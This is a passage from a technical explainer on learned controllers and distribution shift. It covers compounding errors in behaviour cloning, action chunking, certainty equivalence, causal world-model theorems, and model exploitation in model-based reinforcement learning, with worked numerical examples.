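- The clone must use the same rule at every step. With ten independent options for each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, so log|Π| is itself proportional to T and the quadratic growth returns.
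- The expert must be deterministic. If it acts randomly and every step earns a reward, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on the bound without further assumptions about the policies. This doesn't contradict the game experiments, because the kart clone is unlikely to have met the first condition. A linear function of a small image probably cannot reproduce a human's steering exactly.

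The argument also requires that the learner's actions can exactly match the expert's. This is reasonable for button presses, but a steering angle of 2.001° never equals one of 2°. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth function to within an average error of about 1/n from n noiseless examples and still miss the exact value at a new point with probability 1. Both bounds are then useless. Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and found that longer tasks did not make it worse, but a result from one robot task does not rule out problems in others.

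### A stable system that a clone can destabilise

For continuous actions, it makes more sense to measure the size of the error than the probability of one. Small errors stay small if the real system is stable under the clone's control. Suppose the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a factor ρ at each step, after an initial amplification of at most C, and that the clone's action changes at most L times as fast as the state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most

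C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the clone's training error, added up over the steps. (They assume that the cost itself changes gradually with state and action.) With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the factor is 30 however long the task lasts.

However, their main result is that a learner with only demonstrations may be unable to ensure this stability, even if the system is stable without any control and also under the expert. They prove it with two pairs of systems and experts. With the free parameter in their construction set to 0.4, the pairs are:

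| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x₁ | 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ | −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ |
| Next x₂ | −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂ | 0.2x₂ + u₂ |
| Expert's u₁ | −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.6x₁ | 0 |

With no control, both systems return to zero. When each system is controlled by its own expert, x₁ is zero after one step and x₂ shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step.

Now suppose that every demonstration near the origin has x₁ = 0. Both experts then play u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0, and both systems move to the same next state. No amount of such data can reveal which system the learner is dealing with. A smooth policy that fits the data must look, near the origin, like

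u₁ = a·x₁ − 0.6x₂

where the data do not determine a. If x₁ is ever slightly off zero, it is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.9 in system 2. System 1 is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and system 2 only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges do not overlap, so every choice of a destabilises at least one system. The best compromise, a = −0.25, lets errors grow by 15% per step in both. An error of 0.001 then exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

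In System 1, imitating only part of the expert's control causes the failure. Without control, the influence of x₂ stabilises x₁. The expert cancels that influence with −0.6x₂ and replaces it with a correction, −1.4x₁. The clone can learn the cancellation from the demonstrations but not the correction. A controller that did nothing would not match the demonstrations, but it would stabilise both systems, so this is not the conflict the gap metric describes, in which two systems need different controllers.

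Simchowitz and colleagues also need the clone to leave x₁ = 0, so they start half of the runs in a separate region, where the expert's action is a complicated smooth function of the state and takes the system exactly to zero. The clone can only estimate that function, so it lands slightly off zero in the x₁ direction. With n demonstrations, the typical error is about n^(−s/k), where k is the number of relevant variables and s measures the function's smoothness. For s = 2 and k = 4, this is 1/√n.

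The theorem combines these pieces. It describes a family of stable systems with stable experts in which some learning method achieves an error on the expert's states of order n^(−s/k). But for every method that returns a *simple* policy, some member of the family has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

1.05^T · n^(−s/k)

up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may bend. A policy is simple if its average action varies smoothly with the state, any randomness is the same in every state, and it uses neither memory nor a clock. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the error shrinks like 1/√n, offsetting a factor of 131 takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

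The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including methods that are given the cost function. A companion theorem shows that the large costs occur with a fixed probability, so they are not due to a few rare runs. But both are worst-case results. For any method, some system in the family will produce large costs, though a particular cloned controller may still perform well. Both results also depend on the dynamics being unknown to the learner. If the dynamics were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable.

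### More complex policies and better data

A policy that isn't simple can sometimes avoid the problem. In the example, it could alternate between a = −1.4 and a = 0.9. In each system, one of these values brings x₁ to zero, so the error grows by a factor of at most 2.3 before it disappears. A policy that picks one of the two values at random at each step also succeeds eventually. A policy with memory can use x₁'s response to its first action to identify which system it is in, much as the regulators in ForkWorld identified their controls.

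Simchowitz and colleagues simulated several methods on the system from their proof. The expert keeps x₁ at zero, so they measured how far x₁ moved from zero under each method.

- Ordinary behaviour cloning, with a neural network trained on squared error, suffered from strongly compounding errors. Its errors in operation rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell.
- A *diffusion policy*, which generates each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better.
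- *Action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between, improved the diffusion policy further. The team tested chunks of four and eight actions.
- Random actions and no action at all were worse at first, but their errors did not accumulate, and in the end they beat every learned policy.

The team designed this system to be hard for simple policies, so the ranking may not hold for other systems. The success of random actions is also weak evidence that they are useful, because the team measured only how far x₁ strayed, and the system returns to zero by itself.

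The two example systems show how chunking can help. Suppose the clone ignores x₁ (a = 0) and plans each chunk from x₂ alone. During a chunk, the system's own stability has time to act. The table shows how much an error in x₁ changes between the start of one chunk and the start of the next.

| Actions per chunk | Error multiplied by, system 1 | Error multiplied by, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
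| 4 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

With chunks of ten actions, the errors shrink in both systems. Errors grow more over a chunk of four actions than over a single action, but more slowly per step. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks keep learned policies stable if the system is stable in open loop. However, the controller cannot react to a new disturbance until the chunk ends.

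If the uncontrolled system is unstable, no policy is safe in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some such systems, the cost doubles at each step until it reaches a limit, even for policies with memory and arbitrary randomness. The proof requires systems with many variables, but tricks such as alternating can still work in a system with one variable.

Better demonstrations offer another way out. The difficult pairs depend on data that lie on a line, with x₁ always zero. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning works if the expert's states are *well spread*, meaning that they follow a smooth probability density in every direction over a region that contains almost all of them. The expert must keep the system stable, but the system need not be stable without control. If the policies are smooth and the training error is already small enough, the extra cost is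 at most proportional to

T · (training error + √δ)

where δ is the probability that a state lies outside the region or close to its edge. If δ is 0.0001, the second term is 0.01. The constant of proportionality grows with the square of 1/(1 − ρ), so an expert that corrects disturbances slowly gives a much weaker guarantee.

Spread in the data helps because a smooth clone that matches the expert throughout a region must also respond to small deviations in nearly the same way. Good regulation tends to produce data with little spread, as in the normally run house. One solution is to add noise to some of the expert's runs. Zhang and colleagues analyse this practice and explain that the noisy runs show how the expert responds in the directions where errors compound most easily, which its undisturbed runs may never reveal. In the example, a single push that moves x₁ off zero is enough to distinguish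 the two experts, because they respond with opposite signs.

### When a fitted model is nearly right

A designer who fits a dynamics model instead of a policy can get a better result, at least for linear systems. Under *certainty equivalence*, the designer treats the estimated model as exact and computes the best controller for it. Mania, Tu and Recht proved in 2019 that for linear systems with quadratic costs, this controller's excess cost is proportional to the square of the model error when the error is small enough.

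Take the system x′ = a·x + u with random disturbances of variance 1, and let the cost be the long-run average of x² + u². The true a is 1.5, and the lowest possible cost is 2.63. If the designer underestimates a, the excess cost is as follows.

| Estimated a | Model error | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.8 |
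| 0.8 | 0.7 | Unlimited |

Doubling a small model error roughly quadruples the excess cost, because the cost is flat at its minimum. A slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong feedback gain, and a small change near the best gain barely affects the cost.

This reasoning fails for large errors. At an error of 0.6, the excess cost is about eight times what the quadratic rule predicts from the error of 0.1. Beyond about 0.65, the controller is too weak to stabilise the system, and the cost has no limit. The error has the same effect whether the designer estimated *a* badly or *a* changed after a good estimate, so the guarantee covers only small shifts. How small they must be depends on the system. In Doyle's example from the previous section, an actuator 6% stronger than modelled was enough to destabilise an optimal controller.

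The error must also be small in every part of the model that the controller uses. The effect of x₁ on the next state cannot be learned from demonstrations with x₁ = 0, so fitting a linear model to the difficult pairs would leave that effect undetermined, just as cloning leaves the response to x₁ undetermined. If the real system has lags that the model omits, no value of a makes the model correct.

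### Two formal treatments from 2026

Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, uses control theory to study how replacing one of the N training samples and retraining affects a learned controller. He compares the trajectories before and after the replacement and treats the effect of the replaced sample as a disturbance. The difference between the trajectories depends on how much the replacement changes the learned function and how strongly the loop amplifies that change.

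For example, suppose the replacement changes the action by at most ζ. If the loop multiplies existing differences by 0.9 at each step, the trajectories never differ by more than 10ζ. If it multiplies them by 1.1, they can differ by more than 1,100ζ after 50 steps. Fabiani gives an optimisation method for bounding this amplification and notes that ζ is proportional to 1/N for several common learning methods.

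Let η be the largest change in the loss that one replacement can cause, and M the largest possible loss. An existing theorem, which Fabiani uses, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new samples exceeds the average training loss by at most

η + (Nη + M) · √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

(Here δ is the chance that the bound fails.) With N = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.05 if η = 1/N, and about 0.27 if the loop amplifies the change tenfold, so that η = 10/N. A poorly damped loop therefore weakens the guarantee even with the same learning method and data.

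The "robust performance" in the title means robustness to changes in the training sample. The theorem assumes that the training samples and the new ones come independently from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee under distribution shift.

Lippi, whose exoskeleton simulation appeared in the first section, distinguishes three errors related to distribution shift. The *identification error* arises during training, because a controller active during data collection reacts to random disturbances, and a network may learn their effects as part of the system's own behaviour. The *action error* arises when the frozen network changes the states the system visits. The *tracking error* remains when the network continues to learn but its parameters lag behind the best ones.

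His theorem on the action error concerns small deviations in a loop that is already stable. In one dimension, if the loop multiplies deviations by Φ at each step and the network's action is off by a constant e, the state settles at a distance of about

e / (1 − Φ)

from where it should be. With Φ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the distance is 0.1. Lippi argues that any such deviation must reduce performance, because the original operating point minimised the cost. This claim is slightly too strong, since the cost may be flat in some directions. The theorem also predicts a bounded deviation, so it does not explain the simulated runs that diverged. In those runs, according to Lippi, the state left the region where the theorem applies.

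Lippi's remedy is to let the network keep learning, but slowly compared with the system's motion. In the simulation, this reduced the mean squared tracking error to 0.0044, compared with 0.20 for the conventional controller alone and 0.12 for the frozen network. These averages cover only the 36 out of 100 runs in which the frozen network stayed stable, so they understate its error. The results depended heavily on the learning rate. The error was 0.71 when the rate was too low, and 19.3 when the rate was too high and he removed the limit on the size of each update. A classical adaptive controller achieved an error of 0.0062 without a neural network.

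Lippi also proves that learning converges if the learning rate stays below a threshold that depends on the curvature of the loss. He acknowledges that this threshold is impractical to calculate for the simulated system, so he uses the limit on update size as a substitute. The simulation therefore shows that the substitute worked on one oscillator, but it does not test the theorem's condition.

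## Causal theorems: what a regulator must know to survive many shifts

A model can match every statistic of its training data and still be wrong about what happens when somebody changes part of the system. Predicting the effect of such a change requires knowing what causes what. Several recent theorems identify conditions under which a regulator must have this knowledge.

### Two causal structures that fit the same data

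Suppose the pressure in a gas main and an electrical signal can each be high or low. Each is high half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. The signal might be a gauge reading, which the pressure causes, or a command to a compressor, which changes the pressure.

An *intervention* is a change that somebody imposes on a variable from outside, leaving the rest of the mechanism as it was. Suppose a technician forces the signal high. If the signal comes from a gauge, the pressure is still high 50% of the time, but if the signal drives a compressor, the pressure is high 90% of the time.

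A *causal model* predicts the results of interventions as well as the statistics of the undisturbed system. It consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. With p for the pressure and g for the signal, the two models are

P(p, g) = P(p) · P(g | p) for the gauge
P(p, g) = P(g) · P(p | g) for the compressor

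Both models give the same joint distribution. Forcing the signal high replaces the signal's factor and leaves the other unchanged. The probability of high pressure is then 0.5 in the first model, given by P(p), and 0.9 in the second, given by P(p | g = high).

The difference matters to a regulator that controls a valve between the main and a delicate branch line. Closing the valve costs 6 in lost production. Leaving it open costs 10 in damage if the pressure is high and nothing if it is low, so the regulator should close the valve when the probability of high pressure exceeds 60%. In training, the best policy under both models is to close the valve when the signal is high and open it when the signal is low. Once the technician forces the signal high, the best action depends on which model is right. If the signal comes from a gauge, the valve should be open, because the expected cost is 5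 instead of 6. If the signal drives a compressor, the valve should be closed, because closing it costs 6 and leaving it open has an expected cost of 9. More data from the undisturbed system can't show which model is right.

### A theorem about a large family of shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked whether a regulator has to learn a causal model to cope with many such changes, or whether it could manage without one. Their theorems rest on four main assumptions:

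- The decision does not affect any part of the environment that matters to the outcome. The valve meets this condition if closing it leaves the pressure in the main unchanged. A heating controller does not meet it.
- No single policy is best under every possible distribution of the environment.
- The regulator receives a description of each shift before it acts, but it cannot retrain.
- The shifts include every *local intervention* on the environment's variables, and every random mixture of these. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as "force it high" or "swap high and low".

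Theorem 1 concerns a regulator that acts optimally under all of these shifts. An analyst who knows the variables and the utility function can use the regulator's policies alone to recover the causal model of everything upstream of the outcome, including variables the regulator never observes. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition. To control an outcome despite disturbances to its causes, a regulator must take account of how those causes affect the outcome, how their own causes affect them, and so on.

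The third assumption gives the regulator a description of what has changed. Deployed regulators seldom receive one, but because the description makes the task easier, a regulator without it needs at least the same knowledge.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of another without changing its average, when only the average affects the best decision. Such a coincidence would have probability zero if the environment's probabilities were drawn at random from a smooth distribution. But engineered systems are not drawn at random, and a designer may have deliberately balanced two effects.

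Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's result, but it too concerns only behaviour. "Learned a causal model" means that the regulator's policies for all the shifts, taken together, contain the same information as the model.

### Recovering the model from the regulator's choices

The proof is a procedure for questioning the regulator, and the valve shows how it works. The analyst hides the signal from the regulator and describes a mixed intervention. With probability q, somebody forces the signal high. Otherwise, somebody forces the pressure itself high. Let x be the unknown probability of high pressure when the signal is forced high. The overall probability of high pressure is then

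q·x + (1 − q)

The regulator closes the valve when this exceeds 0.6. If the signal comes from a gauge, the regulator closes the valve for small q and starts leaving it open at q = 0.8. Solving 0.8x + 0.2 = 0.6 gives x = 0.5.

If the signal drives a compressor, the regulator closes the valve even at q = 1, so the analyst mixes in the opposite intervention, which forces the pressure low. The overall probability is now q·x. The regulator switches at q = 2/3, which gives x = 0.9.

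The analyst then repeats the procedure with the signal forced low. For a gauge, x is again 0.5, but for a compressor it falls to 0.1. If x depends on the signal, the signal affects the pressure. The analyst can measure x from a single decision between two options because the mixing probability q provides a scale.

Theorem 2 relaxes the optimality requirement. If the regulator's regret is at most δ under every shift, the analyst can recover an approximate model, with errors in the probabilities that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. If δ is 0.5, for example, either valve setting is acceptable whenever the probability of high pressure is between 0.55 and 0.65, so the switch no longer happens at an exact point. The analyst's estimate of x could then be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.56 for the gauge and from 0.83 to 0.98 for the compressor. These ranges are still far enough apart to identify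 the structure, but errors this large could hide a weaker causal link.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, one of which could cause the other, and a decision between two options. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the procedure found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

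The researchers simulated the regulators' decisions instead of training any regulators. They computed the best decision for each query and chose at random between the two options whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. A trained network may make the same mistake in every similar case, and the simulation does not show how well the procedure would handle such errors.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Given the exact causal model and a description of the shift, one can compute an optimal policy, and a model with small errors gives a policy with proportionally small regret. This also holds for any new utility function that depends on the modelled variables, so a causal model helps when the target changes too. However, the theorem shows only that the model contains enough information. A regulator with the model must still find out which shift has occurred and compute the policy.

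Together, the theorems imply that any training method that guarantees low regret under all these shifts must use data, or built-in assumptions, that determine the causal structure. Records of pressure and signal from the undisturbed system do not determine it. Suppose, however, that somebody raises the share of time at high pressure from 50% to 80%. The signal will then be high 74% of the time if it comes from a gauge, but still 50% of the time if it drives the compressor. An analyst who knows that the change was made to the pressure could therefore identify the causal structure from records of the signal alone.

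### Decisions that affect the system

The first assumption excludes most control problems, since a regulator usually acts on the system in order to change it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in this case too. ("Mediation" means that the decision influences the outcome through the environment.)

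A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives a procedure for recovering the model, but it requires more prior knowledge than the earlier procedure. In one example, a controller turns on a sprinkler to keep grass wet without wasting water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The procedure can recover how likely rain is in each month, but the analyst must supply the sprinkler's effect on the grass. This requirement is substantial because learned models often get the effect of the action wrong, as did the network that predicted warmer rooms when the cooling was on.

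When a system changes in steps, the analyst needs to know only the action's effects within the same step, and the procedure can recover its effects on the next step. But the dynamics must stay the same over time. On two consecutive days in the rainy season, an irrigation system seems to have no effect on soil moisture because the ground is already saturated. A model recovered from those days would omit a link that matters in the dry season. The workshop version also covers only optimal policies.

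In an interview for AIhub's *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli suggests that researchers could use adaptable agents to gain causal knowledge about the agents' environments. Researchers would first need to establish that an agent is robust to the whole family of shifts.

### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment's dynamics fixed and vary the goals instead. The regulator sees the full state. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach state A, then take action b, then reach state C", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the regulator's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

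The analyst again offers the regulator choices. Suppose that an action succeeds with unknown probability P. The regulator could bet that 100 attempts will produce at most r successes, or that they will produce more. If it changes its bet at around r = 30, then P is about 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that an analyst can recover every transition probability P in the environment with an error of at most

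√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075. Increasing δ to 0.5 raises it only to about 0.10, so a regulator that often fails at long tasks must still have learned a fairly accurate model. For a rare transition with P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, however, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the regulator need not have learned that the transition is possible.

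The result does not extend to short-sighted regulators. Richens and colleagues also consider a regulator that is optimal for every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, and they prove that its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. This regulator only has to rank its actions. If one action reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, it picks the first, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8.

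The valve regulator also makes a single decision, but an analyst can infer exact probabilities from its choices by mixing interventions in known proportions to vary the environment. When the environment is fixed, the analyst needs long goals with repeated attempts to provide a comparable scale.

These results concern only one kind of shift, a changed target, and they give no guarantee if the dynamics change.

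### Does a regulator without a causal model have to fail?

These theorems imply that if an analyst cannot recover an accurate causal model from the regulator's policies, the regulator must exceed the regret bound under at least one shift in the family. That shift may never occur, so a regulator without a causal model will not necessarily fail when conditions change.

With a real gauge, the rule "close the valve when the signal is high" remains optimal as long as the pressure is high between about 14% and 93% of the time. The rule would pass hundreds of tests that varied how often the pressure is high within this range. It would also pass the corresponding tests with a compressor, because changing how often the signal is high would not change what a high signal implies about the pressure. Success on this narrow family of shifts therefore provides no evidence that the regulator has learned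 which variable is the cause.

The integrator from control theory likewise works with heaters of many different strengths without an estimate of their strength. This is consistent with the causal theorems, because they apply only to controllers that perform near-optimally under a much larger family of shifts.

A single failure is also hard to interpret. Suppose the technician forces the gauge's signal high and the regulator closes the valve. The regulator may have learned the wrong causal direction, it may have the right direction but overestimate how often the pressure is high, or it may not have detected the intervention. Retraining on more causal data would help with the first problem but not the last. An engineer needs several different interventions to tell these explanations apart.

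A test that tolerates too much regret can fail to detect missing causal knowledge. Closing the valve after the signal is forced high has a regret of 1 with a gauge and zero with a compressor. If the engineer accepts a regret of 1, a regulator can pass by closing the valve in both cases, whatever it has learned about the cause.

### Regulators that are competent only in places

Realistic regulators are not uniformly competent, meaning they do not perform well on every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any deterministic regulator that chooses its actions from the current state and goal and is not exactly optimal. For any failure rate δ below 1, there is some sufficiently long goal on which such a regulator does worse than δ allows. This is because small shortfalls compound when a task is repeated. If a regulator has 99% of the best possible chance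 of success at one step, and a goal requires that step 500 times, its chance of achieving the goal is below 1% of the best possible.

This restricts the earlier theorem, whose error bound approaches zero only if the regulator keeps the same failure rate on ever longer goals. Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They use goals whose best success probability depends only on that transition, and require good performance only on those goals. With δ below 0.5, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

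1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ · P(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The table compares the two bounds for P = 0.5.

| Goal length n | Failure rate δ | Bound from competence on all goals | Bound from competence on one transition's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.0076 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0071 | 0.0026 |

The new bound is tighter when the regulator rarely fails. But it does not shrink to zero as goals get longer, so at a failure rate of 0.1 the older bound is tighter for long enough goals, provided the regulator can sustain that rate on all goals.

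A regulator can thus have an accurate model of the transitions it uses and a poor model of the rest. The poor model may go unnoticed until a shift forces the regulator to use those other transitions. Much can depend on a single transition. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a whole web task may fail at the login page.

The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the regulator's choices are consistent with it. An engineer could use the algorithm to audit a regulator in a simulator, where that probability is known. For a real system with unknown dynamics, the engineer would need to measure the probability first, and measure it again after a shift.

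### Planning when the shift is unknown

So far, the regulator has known which shift occurred. A real valve regulator might receive only a high signal, and one reading isn't enough to determine whether the pressure or a technician caused it. If the regulator has a gauge, the two cases need different valve settings, so it must use its memory to distinguish them, as in the theorem on hidden conditions.

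Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe how a regulator could do this. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the regulator sees only part of the state. It keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state. Ceriscioli and Mohan represent each possible shift σ as an intervention on a causal model, and extend the belief to cover every combination of state and shift. After an action and a new reading, the regulator updates it by Bayes' rule:

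new belief(s′, σ) ∝ P(reading | s′) · Σₛ belief(s, σ) · P(s′ | s, action; σ)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the valve regulator's model includes the gauge and initially assigns a 10% probability to the signal being stuck high. For simplicity, let the pressure at each reading be independent of the last. A working gauge gives a high reading half the time and a stuck one always does, so every high reading doubles the odds that the gauge is stuck.

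| High readings in a row | Probability that the signal is stuck | Probability that the pressure is high now | Best valve setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 83% | Closed |
| 4 | 64% | 64% | Closed |
| 5 | 78% | 59% | Open |

At the fifth high reading, the regulator should stop relying on the gauge and open the valve. It infers this without a description of the shift, but only because it has the right causal model and gave a stuck signal a nonzero probability from the start. If that probability had been zero, no number of readings would have raised it.

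Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, as in ordinary POMDP planning, the expected reward of a fixed plan is a linear function of the belief, so the value of the best plan is the highest of several linear functions. In the valve example, closing the valve gives a reward of −6 and leaving it open gives −10 times the probability of high pressure. Standard planning algorithms depend on this structure, so they can still be used. But the belief now has an entry for every combination of state and shift, and the number of plans to compare can grow quickly with the planning horizon. Ceriscioli and Mohan support their framework with proofs but do not test it on a working controller, and the belief update assumes that the shift stays the same while the regulator is trying to identify it.

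Even unlimited data may not identify the shift. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads 75% of the time. One possible intervention leaves every head alone and turns half of the tails into heads. Another turns every tail into a head and half of the heads into tails. Both produce 75% heads, so no record of the altered coin's tosses can distinguish them. But if the underlying coin also changed, so that it always landed heads before the intervention, the first intervention would give 100% heads and the second would give 50%.

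## Experiments on learned models of dynamics

The causal theorems assume a regulator that already performs well, whereas engineers usually start by fitting a network to recorded states and actions. Experiments on such networks test whether a dynamics model that predicts its data accurately is also good enough for choosing actions.

### How optimisation finds a model's errors

A controller based on a learned dynamics model takes three steps to build:

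1. Record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Fit a network that predicts the next state, usually by maximising the *likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded next states.
3. Use the network in place of the real system, either to compare plans, as in MPC, or to train a policy on simulated runs.

The third step causes trouble because the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted value. Suppose it compares 100 plans. Ninety resemble recorded behaviour and have a true value of 10 each, and the model estimates their values with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are unfamiliar and have a true value of only 8 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Although the errors average zero in both groups, about three times in four the plan with the highest estimate is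 an unfamiliar one whose value the model has overestimated. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. A wider search makes it worse, because each additional unfamiliar plan is another chance of a large overestimate.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the gap between the total reward that a policy earns in the model and in the real system:

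gap ≤ c · (√ε₁ + 2√ε₂), where c = √2 · γ · R / (1 − γ)²

Here ε₁ is the model's average error under the policy that collected the data, and ε₂ is the largest difference between that policy and the new one in any state. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical. R is the largest reward per step, and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, c is about 14,000. A model error of 0.0001 then allows a gap of 140, although the total reward cannot exceed 100. With γ = 0.9, the same error allows a gap of 1.3 out of a possible 10.

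Like the bound based on κ in the first section, this one guarantees nothing if the new policy ever takes an action that the old one never took. A designer could keep the new policy close to the old one, but Wei and colleagues point out that the aim is usually to improve on the old policy quickly.

### Training inside a learned game

An early experiment produced a success and some instructive failures. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller for a scenario in the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

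The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict the 64 numbers for the next image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely in the recurrent network's simulation of the game.

In early attempts, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could read the recurrent network's whole internal state, which made such flaws in the model easier to find.

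Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model's predictions more random, so that a trick that depends on an exact sequence of wrong predictions works less reliably. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that the resulting controller survived for an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. It did better in the real game because the added randomness had made the model harder to survive in.

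When the model had very little randomness, its simulated monsters never shot. Controllers trained in that model usually got a perfect score of 2,100 in it, but did worse than random play in the real game. This failure differs from exploitation because the model left out the fireballs, so the controller did not have to search for an error.

A learned model is less risky when the controller is still scored on the real system. In a car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller in the real game and used the learned recurrent network's internal state only as an additional input. Adding this input raised the average score from 632 to 906.

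### Likelihood and control performance

Lambert and colleagues, who named the problem of objective mismatch, measured how closely a model's likelihood tracks the reward of a controller that uses it. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. When they calculated the likelihood on data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. On data that covered the whole range of states and actions, they found no clear trend. Similarly, in the heating study in the first section, prediction error was a useful guide only on data from MPC operation.

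The team also took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions stayed much the same except around one moment in the run. This proves that a good likelihood does not guarantee good control, but because the team searched for such a model deliberately, it does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

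Lambert and colleagues then gave more weight to the training examples that matter for the task. Each example's weight was proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance from an expert's trajectory. This improved control when there were few examples but made results more variable when there were many. Training only on examples very close to the expert's trajectory made control worse, because the controller did not follow that trajectory exactly and the model was unreliable just beside it. The method also requires a good trajectory in advance, which a designer often does not have.

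Wei and colleagues later found 46 papers that propose remedies. The largest group builds on value equivalence, which means judging a model by the values it gives to states. Other remedies correct for the difference between the training data and the data the new policy produces, or train the model and the policy towards a single objective.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Exploitation is hardest to correct in *offline* learning, where the designer has a fixed set of records and cannot try the controller out to collect more. A common response is to make the planner pessimistic:

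penalised reward = predicted reward − λ · uncertainty

The uncertainty might be the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Wei and colleagues cite two such penalties from 2020.

Suppose the uncertainty in the example with 100 plans equals the standard deviation of each estimate's error. With λ = 1, the chance of choosing an unfamiliar plan falls from about 75% to 17%, and with λ = 2 to about 1%. But the penalty also makes the planner reject good plans. If a single unfamiliar plan worth 12 competes with the ninety familiar ones, the planner chooses it 81% of the time without a penalty and 15% with λ = 2.

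In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) criticise this caution, arguing that methods based on uncertainty often underestimate how much of the state space is safe. They instead learn a *barrier function* B, which is negative in unsafe states. Its value in a state is the smaller of the present safety margin and the highest value of B that the system can reach at the next step. Finding that highest value over all actions would require predictions for unrecorded actions, so the method uses only recorded ones, with a form of regression that gives more weight to better outcomes. If recorded actions from similar states led to values of −1 and 1, an ordinary average would be 0, but this regression gives a value closer to 1.

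Tayal and colleagues report substantially fewer safety violations with their method than with the others they tested. But their safety proof assumes that learning introduces no errors, and the controller still needs a dynamics model during operation to turn B into a safe action.

A penalty based on estimated uncertainty can also be too lenient if that estimate is not high where the model is wrong, and a recent study found a common situation in which this happens.

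### Models that ignore the action

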